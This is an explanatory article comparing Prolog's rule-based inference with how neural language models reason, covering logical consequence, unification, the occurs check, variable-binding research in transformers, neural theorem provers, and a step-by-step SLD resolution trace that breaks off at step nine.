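# Prolog and neural language models as two ways of doing logic on a computer

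## What it means for a computer to draw a logical conclusion

Prolog and neural language models can both answer questions that call for logical reasoning, but in very different ways. In Prolog, a programming language from 1972, the programmer writes facts and rules, and a built-in procedure works out what follows from them. A neural language model is a program that has learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model of this kind can often answer the same questions in ordinary English, although nobody wrote a list of rules or a reasoning procedure into it.

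Comparing the two takes a standard of correctness that does not depend on either design. Logic supplies one.

### Logical consequence

A statement is a *logical consequence* of some premises if it is true in every situation in which the premises are all true. For example, suppose that Ann is a parent of Bob, and that every parent of a person is an ancestor of that person. It follows that Ann is an ancestor of Bob, because there is no situation in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

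The modern form of this definition goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* states it in terms of models. A model fixes a collection of objects and what each name and relation word stands for, so "every situation" covers changes of meaning as well as changes of fact. The argument still works if "parent" means "creditor" and "ancestor" means "enemy". If Ann is a creditor of Bob, and every creditor of a person is an enemy of that person, then Ann is an enemy of Bob. The premises need not be true, because the definition concerns only what would have to hold if they were.

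Some arguments look good but fail the test. Suppose, to adapt an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, that every pupil at a school loves football and that Kelly does not go there. It does not follow that Kelly does not love football, because people outside the school may love it too. A conclusion can also be very probable without following from the premises. If all the swans anyone has observed are white, the next swan is probably white, but it may be black.

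Suppose Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son. Anyone who understands the word "cousin" will agree that Peter is Greg's cousin, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers deny that this follows logically, because it depends on the meaning of "cousin" and not on the form of the sentences. The conclusion does follow logically if we add a premise that defines cousins. Prolog has only the premises that someone has written down, while a language model has learned the meaning of "cousin" from its training text and may use it even if no one states it.

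### Soundness, completeness and accuracy

A computer cannot check every possible situation, since there are infinitely many, so it needs a procedure that works on the sentences themselves. Such a procedure is *sound* if everything it derives is a logical consequence of its premises, and *complete* if it can derive every logical consequence of its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) proves that a standard set of rules for "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some" has both properties. Genesereth and Ginsberg (1985), in *Logic Programming*, attribute both properties to resolution refutation, a proof method closely related to Prolog's. A sound procedure can still derive a false statement if one of its premises is false.

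*Accuracy*, by contrast, is the share of a particular set of questions that a procedure answers correctly. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) measured the accuracy of eight language models. They generated 100 small logic programs at each level of difficulty and asked two questions about each, one whose answer follows from the program and one whose answer does not. Guessing therefore scores 0.5 on average.

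On a test of 200 questions where half the conclusions are provable, a procedure that always answers "not provable" scores 0.5. It is sound, because it never derives anything, but it is as incomplete as a procedure can be. A procedure that always answers "provable" is complete but unsound, and it also scores 0.5, so the score doesn't distinguish the two. Even a perfect score doesn't establish soundness, because the procedure could still get another question wrong. Soundness and completeness are claims about all possible premises, and establishing them takes a proof based on how the procedure works. No such proof exists for a full-size language model, so most of the evidence about its reasoning consists of scores on selected questions.

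### Facts, rules and queries

Here is a complete Prolog program about a small family.

```
parent(ann,bob).
parent(bob,cal).
parent(cal,dee).
ancestor(X,Y) :- parent(X,Y).
ancestor(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), ancestor(Z,Y).
```

Lower-case words name particular people and relations. Capital letters are variables, which can stand for anyone. The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma between two conditions means "and". Read aloud, the five lines are:

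| Line | In English |
|---|---|
| `parent(ann,bob).` | Ann is a parent of Bob. |
| `parent(bob,cal).` | Bob is a parent of Cal. |
| `parent(cal,dee).` | Cal is a parent of Dee. |
| `ancestor(X,Y) :- parent(X,Y).` | For any X and Y, X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y. |
| `ancestor(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), ancestor(Z,Y).` | For any X, Y and Z, X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is an ancestor of Y. |

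Each line is a clause, called a *fact* if it has no conditions and a *rule* if it does. The last rule uses the ancestor relation in its own conditions, so two rules can cover a family line of any length.

All five lines are *Horn clauses*, each with one conclusion and zero or more conditions joined by "and". (More precisely, they are definite clauses, since a Horn clause can also have no conclusion.) Genesereth and Ginsberg give an example that doesn't fit this form: if Art is Bob's parent, then Art is Bob's mother or Bob's father. Pure Prolog has no direct way to write this sentence because it has two alternative conclusions.

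A *query* is a question put to the program, such as `?- ancestor(ann,dee).` Prolog returns "true" for this query because the five clauses imply that Ann is an ancestor of Dee. Cal is a parent of Dee, so by the shorter rule Cal is an ancestor of Dee. Bob is a parent of Cal, so by the longer rule Bob is also an ancestor of Dee. Applying the longer rule again shows that Ann is too. A query can also contain a variable. For `?- ancestor(ann,W).`, Prolog returns Ann's descendants Bob, Cal and Dee.

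Prolog works backwards from the question. Its inference step, SLD resolution, finds a rule whose conclusion matches the goal and replaces the goal with that rule's conditions. Unification does the matching by finding values for the variables that make the goal and the conclusion identical.

### Where Prolog came from

Prolog grew out of an attempt to make a computer converse in French. Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille wanted to type in French sentences and get answers to questions about them, which required an automatic theorem prover. In 1971 they invited Robert Kowalski, a logician at Edinburgh who had helped to invent an efficient proof method, and he returned in the spring of 1972. Kowalski's central idea was that Horn clauses can be read as procedures. "A if B and C" is a statement about the world and also an instruction to show A by showing B and then C. Philippe Roussel wrote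 the first Prolog system that year. *The Early Years of Logic Programming* (Kowalski, 1988) dates it to the summer, and *The birth of Prolog* (Colmerauer and Roussel, 1992) dates it to the autumn. The group had restricted the proof method to make it faster, and they believed they were giving up completeness. Kowalski later showed that the restriction preserves completeness when every clause is a Horn clause, though he disliked Prolog's search order, which can miss some proofs. The first large Prolog program had 610 clauses. Its users told it, in French, that every psychiatrist is a person, that every person he analyses is sick, and that Jacques is a psychiatrist in Marseille. It answered that Jacques is a person. Asked whether Jacques is sick, it answered that it did not know, which was correct because the premises don't settle the question.

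Prolog has never been a mainstream language, but it is still used for work that consists largely of applying rules. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) lists program analysis, software verification, theorem proving and parsing among its successes. IBM also used it for language processing in Watson, its question-answering system. More recently, Prolog has been used alongside language models. *PrologMCP* (2026) presents a standard interface for AI agents to call Prolog as a tool, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues used a Prolog system to verify the correct answers to their test questions.

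### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on *tokens*, pieces of text that are typically a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In a single run, it takes a sequence of tokens and computes only the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers, often many billions of them. They start out random, and training sets their values. The training software runs the model on a passage of text, takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce −log *p*. This penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Developers repeat the step over an enormous quantity of text, then train the model further to follow instructions. Nobody enters a rule about ancestors. If the finished model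 handles ancestors well, that is because doing so helped it predict text or improved its results in the later training.

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers. It first turns each token into a long list of numbers, and every layer then updates every list. Part of the update is *attention*, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list. The layer gives the available tokens weights that add up to 1 and mixes in information from each token in proportion to its weight. This lets the list for the word "Dee" in a question include information from a sentence about Dee several lines earlier. The layer also contains a small network that processes each list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

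To write a reply, the software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This random choice, called *sampling*, means the same question can get different answers, unless the operator sets the software to always take the most probable token. Pure Prolog gives the same answers in the same order every time it runs the same program.

For a language model, the ancestor program becomes a short paragraph: "Ann is a parent of Bob. Bob is a parent of Cal. Cal is a parent of Dee. Anyone's parent is their ancestor, and a parent of anyone's ancestor is also their ancestor. Is Ann an ancestor of Dee?" If the model produces "Yes" as its next token, the whole inference has to take place within one pass through the layers. Or the model may first write that Cal is Dee's ancestor because Cal is Dee's parent, that Bob is therefore Dee's ancestor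 too, and that the same goes for Ann. These intermediate steps are called a *chain of thought*. Each written step becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so the model can use earlier steps in later ones.

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. A common training method is to let the model attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforce the attempts that reach the right answer. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) are early examples. The chains can be very long. Al-Negheimish and colleagues allowed most of their models 64,000 tokens of output per question and the Qwen3.5 models 82,000, but the Qwen3.5 models still sometimes ran out before they reached an answer.

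### Fixed and learned procedures

Prolog treats a program's rules as data for its inference procedure. Genesereth and Ginsberg stress that this procedure stays the same whatever the subject, so writing a program amounts to describing the subject. If Dee has a daughter called Eve, the programmer adds `parent(dee,eve).` and Prolog includes her when answering later queries about ancestors. Kowalski summarized the division between description and procedure as Algorithm = Logic + Control. Prolog fixes the control, so the programmer improves a program by improving its logic.

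Training gives a language model both its knowledge and its procedure, stored in the same parameters. No line of code defines "ancestor" or specifies how to apply a definition. If the sentence about ancestors were removed from the English paragraph, a capable model would very probably still answer yes, because it has learned how people use the word. Prolog cannot derive any ancestors without the two rules in its program.

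Stating the rules in the prompt makes the premises explicit, as they are in Prolog, but the model may still draw on what it learned in training instead. Al-Negheimish and colleagues wrote their problems in Prolog notation rather than English partly to reduce that risk. The model still applies the rules through a learned procedure, and experiments are needed to determine how closely that procedure follows them.

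## Matching a general rule to a particular case

The rule `ancestor(X,Y) :- parent(X,Y).` names no specific people. To apply it to a question about Cal and Dee, a reasoner has to replace X with Cal and Y with Dee throughout the rule. Prolog does this with unification, an exact procedure that either finds suitable values or fails. A neural network has no such procedure built in, and researchers have argued for decades over whether it can learn one.

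### Terms and substitutions

Unification compares *terms*. A term is a constant such as `ann`, a variable such as `X`, or a function symbol with terms as its arguments, such as `f(Y)`. Terms can nest, as in `g(f(a),Y)`. Function symbols in Prolog group several things under one label and don't compute anything. For example, the textbook section *Function Symbols and Data Structures* uses `ce(1969,jul,20)` for the date of the first moon landing, where `ce` is short for "common era". Statements such as `parent(ann,bob)` have the same form, so unification can match them too.

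A *substitution* pairs variables with the terms that will replace them. Martelli and Montanari (1982) define applying a substitution as replacing every occurrence of its variables at the same time. Applying {X/cal, Y/dee} to `ancestor(X,Y)` gives `ancestor(cal,dee)`. A substitution that makes two terms identical is a *unifier* of those terms.

Two terms can have many unifiers. The goal `ancestor(ann,W)` and the rule's conclusion `ancestor(X,Y)` become identical under {X/ann, Y/bob, W/bob}, but also under {X/ann, Y/W}, which leaves W open. The second is the *most general unifier*, meaning that every other unifier comes from it by filling in more variables. Any two terms that can be unified have a most general unifier, which is unique apart from the names of the variables. Prolog always uses the most general unifier, because setting W to `bob` at this stage would rule out the answers Cal and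 Dee.

### The algorithm

The logician J. Alan Robinson published a unification algorithm in 1965 as part of resolution, the proof method on which Prolog's is based. The algorithm finds the first place where two terms differ. If one of the differing pieces is a variable that does not occur in the other, the algorithm replaces the variable with the other piece and starts again. Otherwise it fails. Martelli and Montanari later recast the task as solving a set of equations. *A Note on Occur-Check* (Drabent, 2021) lists six actions for their method, which the computer performs in any order until none applies.

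| Equation | Action |
|---|---|
| f(s₁,…,sₙ) = f(t₁,…,tₙ) | Replace it with s₁ = t₁, …, sₙ = tₙ. |
| f(…) = g(…), where f and g differ | Stop and fail. |
| X = X | Delete it. |
| t = X, where t is not a variable | Turn it round: X = t. |
| X = t, where X is not in t but occurs in another equation | Put t in place of X in all the other equations. |
| X = t, where t contains X and is not X itself | Stop and fail. |

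A constant counts as a function symbol with no arguments, so the first action removes `a = a` and the second makes `a = b` fail.

Take `p(X, f(Y))` and `p(g(Z), f(a))`. The first action applies twice:

```
p(X, f(Y)) = p(g(Z), f(a))
X = g(Z),  f(Y) = f(a)
X = g(Z),  Y = a
```

No action applies to the last line, so it is the answer. Replacing `X` with `g(Z)` and `Y` with `a` turns both terms into `p(g(Z), f(a))`, and `Z` stays unbound. Knight (1989), in *Unification*, gives a pair that also needs the fifth action. Matching `f(X,Y)` with `f(g(Y,a), h(a))` gives `X = g(Y,a)` and `Y = h(a)`. The fifth action then replaces `Y` in the first equation with `h(a)`, so `X = g(h(a),a)`.

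The terms `p(X, f(X))` and `p(a, f(b))` don't match. The equations are X = a and f(X) = f(b), and the second reduces to X = b. Substituting `a` for X gives a = b, which fails. Each pair of arguments matches separately, but X can't be both `a` and `b`.

The procedure always stops. The fifth action can be used only once on each variable, because afterwards that variable occurs only on the left of its own equation, and there are finitely many variables. Between uses of the fifth action, the others can only shorten the set or reverse equations, which cannot go on forever. Drabent also proves that no action changes the set of solutions, so the order of the actions does not affect the result. The result can be very long, though. If X₁ = f(X₀,X₀), X₂ = f(X₁,X₁) and so on, the value of X₃₀ contains more than a billion copies of X₀. Efficient implementations store a repeated part once and point to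 it.

### Renaming the variables of a rule

The X in a rule means "anyone" and is unrelated to an X in the query or in another use of the same rule. Prolog therefore gives a rule fresh variables, say X1, Y1 and Z1, each time it uses the rule. Logicians call this *standardizing apart*.

If Prolog did not rename a clause's variables each time it used the clause, it would miss conclusions that do follow. To show that Ann is an ancestor of Dee, it would set X to Ann and Y to Dee in the longer ancestor rule, find that Ann is a parent of Bob, and arrive at the goal `ancestor(bob,dee)`. That goal needs the same rule again, but X would still stand for Ann, and the proof would fail because `ann` does not match `bob`. A query can also share a variable name with a clause. Given the clause `likes(X,pizza).`, which means that everyone likes pizza, the query `?- likes(tom,X).` would fail because X would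 have to be both `tom` and `pizza`.

Fresh variables also let an answer build up in pieces. *Function Symbols and Data Structures* works through a query that separates the last element of the list [l,i,s,t] from the rest, using the rule `append([A|X],Y,[A|Z]) :- append(X,Y,Z).`, where [A|X] is a list with first element A and remainder X. The first use of the rule sets F, the unknown front part, to [l|X1]. The second sets X1 to [i|X2], and the third sets X2 to [s|X3]. A fact about the empty list then sets X3 to [], so F is [l,i,s] and the last element is t. In these matches, the goal and the rule each fill in variables of the other.

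### The occurs check

The sixth action in the table is the *occurs check*. X cannot equal f(X), because replacing X by f(X) gives f(f(X)), then f(f(f(X))), and so on without end. Most Prolog systems leave the check out.

The SICStus Prolog manual calls leaving out the occurs check "a conscious design decision". Without the check, Prolog links a variable to a term in a single step, however large the term is. With it, the system must search the whole term for the variable, so linking a variable to a million-element list would mean walking through the list. The manual treats this link as the basic operation of Prolog and argues that a practical language needs its basic operations to take constant time.

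The cost is that Prolog can give an unsound answer. Consider a program with one fact, in which s(X) means the number after X:

```
less(X, s(X)).
```

The fact `less(X, s(X)).` means that every number is less than the next one. The query `?- less(Y,Y).` asks whether some number is less than itself. After renaming, the equations are Y = X1 and Y = s(X1), which give X1 = s(X1). The occurs check would correctly make this match fail, but a Prolog system without the check succeeds. The fact is true of the whole numbers and the answer is false, so the answer is not a logical consequence of the program. Early systems could also loop on such a match. The tutorial page *The occurs check* shows that newer versions of SICStus and SWI-Prolog instead give an endlessly nested term, X = father(father(father(…))), for the query `father(X) = X`.

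Programmers can request the occurs check with `unify_with_occurs_check`, which is part of standard Prolog and is documented alongside the ordinary `=` in GNU Prolog's *Term unification*. They seldom need it. Drabent writes that the unsound version, which omits the check, "usually creates no problems in practice", and works out conditions under which it is safe. One such condition is that the two terms share no variables and at least one of them contains no variable twice. Renaming ensures that they share no variables. In the ancestor program no conclusion of a rule repeats a variable, so no query to it needs the check. The condition doesn't cover matching the query `less(Y,Y)` to the conclusion `less(X, s(X))`, because both repeat a variable.

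Matching without the occurs check can still give the right result for a pair of terms that would fail the check. In Drabent's example, `p(a, f(X), X)` and `p(b, Y, Y)`, the last two arguments would make X equal f(X), but the match fails with or without the check because `a` and `b` differ.

### The dispute over variable binding

To *bind* a variable is to link it to a value for the length of one task. A conventional computer does this in memory, where the variable is an address and the value is whatever the program has stored there. A neural network has only lists of numbers and the arithmetic that transforms them, so it needs another way to record that X is Cal and Y is Dee, and not the reverse.

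In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed a way to bind variables to values with products of vectors. To bind X to Cal and Y to Dee, the network stores the matrix M = **c**rᵀ + **d**uᵀ, where r = (1,0) and u = (0,1) are the vectors for X and Y, and **c** and **d** are the vectors for Cal and Dee. Multiplying M by r gives back **c**, because r·r = 1 and u·r = 0, and multiplying M by u gives back **d**. Swapping the two people produces a different matrix. If the vectors for X and Y are not orthogonal, the result is a blend of both people. Smolensky designed this scheme by hand, so it shows that numbers can represent bindings but not that training will find such a representation.

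Gary Marcus argued from 1998 on that the neural networks of the time did not learn general rules. He trained one to copy binary numbers using only even examples, which end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it still put 0 at the end. Copying means applying one rule, "the output is X", whatever X is. The network had instead learned each digit separately, and its unit for the last digit had only been trained to produce 0. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) describes a further argument from Marcus's side, made by theorists who accept that a network could behave systematically but hold that it would then merely be implementing a symbolic machine with explicit binding operations.

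### Lookup by similarity

Transformers came later, and their attention step resembles a memory lookup. From the list of numbers for each token, an attention layer computes a *key* vector, a *value* vector and a *query* vector (unrelated to a Prolog query). To update a token, it compares that token's query vector q with the key kᵢ of each available token and adds up the values vᵢ in proportion to the results:

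wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ),  output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

(Real models also scale the products by a constant.) Suppose the products for three tokens are 6, 2 and 0. The weights are then about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002, so the output is close to the first token's value. A larger gap between the largest product and the others brings the result closer to an exact lookup.

Unification tests whether two symbols are identical, so `a = b` fails. Attention measures how similar two vectors are, and its weights always add up to 1. If there are three tokens and their keys all have the same dot product with the query, each token gets a third of the weight and the output is a mixture of all three values. Attention has no built-in way to fail, so a network has to learn another way to represent that nothing matched.

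### A transformer that learned to follow assignments

Wu and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can turn this operation into variable binding. They generated 500,000 programs of 17 lines, made up of 16 assignments and a last line that names the variable to look up. This is a shortened example from their paper:

```
a = 1
b = a
d = 2
e = d
c = b
f = e
#c:
```

The answer is 1, because c takes its value from b, b takes its value from a, and a is 1. The lines for d, e and f are distractors. In the full programs, the chain leading to the answer has one to four assignments, with each length equally common. Wu and colleagues made long distractor chains common so that picking the longest chain would not work. Prolog solves the same problem by unification. The query `?- A = 1, B = A, C = B.` sets C to 1, and unification works the same way on longer chains.

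The model was a transformer with 12 layers, 37.8 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer. A head is one of several lookups that a layer runs side by side. The researchers trained the model from random parameters on 450,000 of these programs and no other data, then tested it on 49,000 others.

Its accuracy rose in three phases. For the first 800 training steps it was about 12%. The model had learned that the answer is a digit, and picking a digit at random would score 10%. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, and between steps 1,200 and 14,000 the model relied on a shortcut. It gave the number on the first line, or the number on the second line if there was one. This took accuracy above 90% when the answer was on the first line. The shortcut often worked because the generator tended to put the starting number of a long chain near the top. In the third phase, from step 34,000 to step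 105,400, accuracy climbed to more than 99.9% on chains of every length. Five more runs from different random starting points went through the same phases. In another run, the researchers held back 10% of the combinations of variable and number until the test, and the model did about as well, so memorized pairs cannot explain the result.

To find out how the finished model worked, Wu and colleagues altered its internal state during a run. They ran the model on a program and on a copy with a different number at the start of the chain. They then replaced the internal state at one token and one layer in the first run with the state from the same place in the second. If the model then produced the number from the copy, that location carried the value.

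The value moved along the chain in successive layers from 6 to 9, appearing at the right-hand side of the first assignment, then of the next. One head in layer 6 performed most of the first step, with a smaller contribution from one in layer 7. Heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 performed the second and third steps, and three heads in layer 11 moved the result to the end of the program. The head in layer 8 contributed to both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model represents bindings similarly at each step. In programs with four assignments, the trace disappeared after the second one, so the account is incomplete for the longest chains.

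The model also represented digits separately from variable names. The researchers found 10 directions in the lists of numbers that encode the digit and 26 that encode the name. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs had the expected effect on the answer in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did in 87%.

However, when the researchers tried to read the values of all the variables from a single list of numbers, they recovered the complete set in under 9% of cases. They conclude that the model tracks only the bindings it needs. But the query comes last, and information in this model flows only left to right, so what the model computes on the earlier lines cannot depend on which variable the query names. Each line may hold the value of its own variable, with no single place holding them all.

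The model kept the shortcut after it learned the general mechanism. When the answer was on the first line of a program with two or more assignments in the chain, the first layer still moved the number directly to the final token instead of following the chain. Interventions on that route succeeded more than 80% of the time throughout training. The general mechanism overrides the shortcut only when the two would give different answers.

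Both routes give the right answer on the ordinary test, where accuracy is 99.9%, but their results differ on programs of other lengths. Wu and colleagues tested programs of 2 to 25 lines. When the answer was on the second line or later, accuracy stayed high at every length. When it was on the first line, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The researchers also tested chains of up to 13 assignments, more than three times the longest in training, and accuracy stayed high when the answer was on the third line or later.

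This weakens the claim that networks cannot learn to bind variables, since this one had no built-in binding operation. But the model did only part of what unification does. It never had to match nested terms, detect when a variable would need two different values, or report that nothing matches.

### Binding in large pretrained models

A small network trained on one kind of program may not resemble a model trained on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues review earlier studies that looked for binding inside such models. In 2023 Davies and colleagues examined LLaMA-13B, a language model from Meta, on arithmetic tasks with variables. They traced the retrieval of the variables' values to nine attention heads and one of the small networks that follow them.

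In 2024 Feng and Steinhardt found a more general mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families. When a text pairs people with attributes, these models add matching vectors, called *binding IDs*, to the lists of numbers that represent each person and their attribute. Binding IDs taken from one task still worked in another. Dai and colleagues found that part of the binding information is about order, such as first person and first attribute. Editing that part changed which attribute the model attached to which person.

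A model can bind correctly and still give a wrong answer. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt built probes that read bindings, such as which occupation belongs to which person, from a model's internal state. The probes stayed fairly accurate even when bias or a deliberately misleading prompt made the model's written output unfaithful to the text.

### Soft unification

Some researchers have combined the two approaches by keeping Prolog's procedure but relaxing its requirement that symbols be identical. Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, gave each constant and relation a vector that training can adjust. Their *neural theorem prover* works backwards from a goal through rules and handles variables symbolically, as Prolog does. Where Prolog tests whether two symbols are equal, the prover computes a score, exp(−d), from the distance d between their vectors, so identical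 symbols score 1. A proof gets the score of its worst match, and a goal gets the score of its best proof.

Suppose the program contains the rule that X is `grandfatherOf` Y if X is `fatherOf` Z and Z is `parentOf` Y, along with the facts that Abe is Homer's father and Homer is Bart's parent. The goal `grandpaOf(abe,bart)` fails in Prolog because `grandpaOf` and `grandfatherOf` are different symbols. If training has put the two words 0.1 apart, the neural theorem prover matches them with a score of 0.90. The two facts match exactly, so the whole proof scores 0.90. The programmer doesn't have to write a rule for each synonym.

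The vectors also let the prover fill in missing facts. Rocktäschel and Riedel tested it on four collections of facts, and on three of them it outperformed ComplEx, then a leading method for this task. The prover can also learn new rules if a person supplies a template such as "r(X,Y) if s(X,Z) and t(Z,Y)". Training then determines the relations r, s and t.

But two names with similar vectors do not necessarily refer to the same thing. Rocktäschel and Riedel note that if the vectors for Lisa and Maggie are close, the two probably have the same parents and live in the same city. If Lisa plays the saxophone, the same calculation also gives a high score to the claim that Maggie does. The score is not the probability that a conclusion follows, and no threshold separates conclusions that follow from those that don't.

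Soft matching also takes a lot of computation. Mismatched symbols never end a line of proof, so each goal matches every fact with the right number of arguments. With 1,000 facts, a rule with two conditions has a million combinations to score. Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale*, found this infeasible even for small collections and made it practical by following only the highest-scoring proofs. To avoid endless loops, the original prover never applies the same rule with variables twice in one proof, so it can't use the normal proof that Ann is an ancestor of Dee, which applies the longer ancestor rule twice.

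Training has a related weakness. According to *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration* (2019), each step adjusts only the two vectors in the worst match of the best proof. The vectors start random, so a proof that happens to score well at first tends to get all the adjustments, and a better rule may never get any.

Cingillioglu and Russo (2019), in *Learning Invariants through Soft Unification*, trained a neural network to learn which symbols are variables. The network starts from one solved example and learns a number between 0 and 1 for each symbol, which represents how freely the symbol can change. It then uses attention to find a counterpart for the symbol in a new problem, and blends the two in proportion to that number. Starting from "Bernhard is a frog, Lily is a frog, Lily is green, so Bernhard is green", it learned a single pattern that solved every example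 of one question-answering task.

The network with soft unification did much worse on small logic programs. With hints about which clause to use at each step, its average error was 27.4%, compared with 31.5% for a similar network without soft unification. Without hints, its error was 37.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. It picked exactly the symbols that should be variables in 23 of 36 cases with hints and 7 of 36 without. It sometimes linked one variable to two values, such as a person and a room. In another case it linked two variables to the same constant, and Cingillioglu and Russo could only speculate about how it distinguished `p(q)` from `p(q,q)`. Prolog never confuses these because they have different numbers of arguments.

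In *Neural Unification for Logic Reasoning over Natural Language* (2021), Picco, Hoang and colleagues trained a network to imitate unification on English sentences. One part learned to check whether a statement is among the given facts. Another learned to turn a harder question into one the first part could answer, for example "Bob is green" into "Bob is rough". The version trained on two-step questions scored 64.9% on those, 44.0% on one-step questions and 34.4% on questions that only needed a fact. A procedure that really replaced a goal with a simpler one should be more accurate on the shorter questions. Picco and colleagues warn that a bias in the true and false labels makes accuracy rise with the number of steps.

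### A rule that swaps its arguments

The rule `p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X).` is a demanding test of binding, because X and Y change places between the conclusion and the first condition. Here it is with words that have a meaning, followed by three facts:

```
heir(X,Y) :- parent(Y,X), alive(X).
parent(ann,bob).
alive(ann).
alive(bob).
```

For `?- heir(bob,ann).`, unification sets X to `bob` and Y to `ann`. The conditions become `parent(ann,bob)` and `alive(bob)`, which are both facts, so Prolog returns "true". For `?- heir(ann,bob).`, the first condition becomes `parent(bob,ann)`. The only parent fact is `parent(ann,bob)`, and the query fails because `bob` does not match `ann`.

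A neural theorem prover handles variables symbolically, so it carries out the swap in the rule exactly. The uncertainty comes when it matches the result with a fact. For the false claim that Ann is Bob's heir, it compares `parent(bob,ann)` with `parent(ann,bob)`, and the score depends on how far apart the vectors for Ann and Bob are. At a distance of 2 the claim scores 0.14, and at a distance of 0.2 it scores 0.82. Training penalizes high scores for a sample of unlisted statements, which may push the two vectors apart but does not guarantee it.

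*From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives a similar example. From the fact `mother(an,bob)` (An is Bob's mother), a neural theorem prover can prove the true goal `child(bob,an)` (Bob is An's child) by matching `child` with `mother`, `bob` with `an`, and `an` with `bob`. The false goal `mother(bob,an)` needs the same two matches between names, but its relation matches exactly. When matched against this fact, the false goal therefore always scores at least as high as the true one.

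A language model receives the rule as a sentence: "A person is someone's heir if that someone is their parent and the person is alive." "Is Bob Ann's heir?" and "Is Ann Bob's heir?" contain the same two names, so a lookup by name alone finds the same fact for both, "Ann is a parent of Bob", and cannot distinguish the questions. The model also needs to represent who is the parent and who is the child, and to swap those roles when it applies the rule. Wu's small transformer learned something related, since `b = a` gives b the value of a and not the reverse, but its task never required swapping two values.

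A model that writes out its reasoning can state the variable bindings in words: "X is Bob and Y is Ann, so Ann must be a parent of Bob." When it generates later tokens, it can look up the names in the order the rule requires. But the model also produces that sentence by prediction, and it can write the names in the wrong order.

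## How Prolog derives an answer from rules

Unification determines whether one rule applies to one goal. Answering a query usually takes a chain of such matches, which Prolog builds by SLD resolution. It often has to abandon one chain and backtrack to try another.

### SLD resolution

A goal is a list of statements that Prolog still has to prove, such as `parent(ann,Z), ancestor(Z,dee)`. Each statement in the list is an *atom*. If the goal is A₁, …, Aₘ, one step of SLD resolution goes as follows:

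1. Select one of the atoms, Aₖ.
2. Take a clause of the program and give it fresh variables. Write it as A :- B₁, …, Bₙ, where n is 0 if the clause is a fact.
3. Find the most general unifier θ of Aₖ and A. If there is none, the clause does not apply.
4. Put B₁, …, Bₙ in the place of Aₖ and apply θ to the whole list. The new goal is (A₁, …, Aₖ₋₁, B₁, …, Bₙ, Aₖ₊₁, …, Aₘ)θ.

A fact has no conditions, so matching one removes an atom from the list of goals and adds nothing. When the list is empty, nothing remains to prove, so the query succeeds. The answer is the values that the combined substitutions give to the query's variables.

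Apt and van Emden (1982), in *Contributions to the Theory of Logic Programming*, call a derivation that reaches the empty goal a *refutation*. They treat a goal as a denial, such as "Ann is not an ancestor of Dee", and the empty goal as a contradiction. SLD stands for "SL resolution for Definite clauses"; SL resolution is an earlier, more general proof method.

These steps leave open which atom to select and which clause to try. Prolog selects the leftmost atom and tries the clauses from top to bottom. If no clause fits, it *backtracks*, which means it returns to the most recent goal that still has an untried clause, undoes the substitutions made since then, and carries on with the next clause.

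### A query step by step

Here is the family program again, with its clauses numbered:

```
parent(ann,bob).                              % 1
parent(bob,cal).                              % 2
parent(cal,dee).                              % 3
ancestor(X,Y) :- parent(X,Y).                 % 4
ancestor(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), ancestor(Z,Y).  % 5
```

For `?- ancestor(ann,dee).`, Prolog goes through the following steps. The numbers on the variables distinguish the fresh copies of each rule.

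| Step | Goal | Clause | Substitution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ancestor(ann,dee)` | 4 | {X1/ann, Y1/dee} | New goal `parent(ann,dee)` |
| 2 | `parent(ann,dee)` | 1, 2, 3 | none | Fails. Clause 1 has `bob` in place of `dee`, and clauses 2 and 3 don't begin with `ann`. Back to the goal of step 1. |
| 3 | `ancestor(ann,dee)` | 5 | {X2/ann, Y2/dee} | New goal `parent(ann,Z2), ancestor(Z2,dee)` |
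| 4 | `parent(ann,Z2), ancestor(Z2,dee)` | 1 | {Z2/bob} | New goal `ancestor(bob,dee)` |
| 5 | `ancestor(bob,dee)` | 4 | {X3/bob, Y3/dee} | New goal `parent(bob,dee)` |
| 6 | `parent(bob,dee)` | 1, 2, 3 | none | Fails. Clause 2 has `cal` in place of `dee`, and clauses 1 and 3 don't begin with `bob`. Back to the goal of step 5. |
| 7 | `ancestor(bob,dee)` | 5 | {X4/bob, Y4/dee} | New goal `parent(bob,Z4), ancestor(Z4,dee)` |
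| 8 | `parent(bob,Z4), ancestor(Z4,dee)` | 2, after 1 fails | {Z4/cal} | New goal `ancestor(cal,dee)` |
| 9 | `ancestor(cal,dee)` | 4 | {X5/cal, Y5/dee} | New goal `parent(cal,dee)` |
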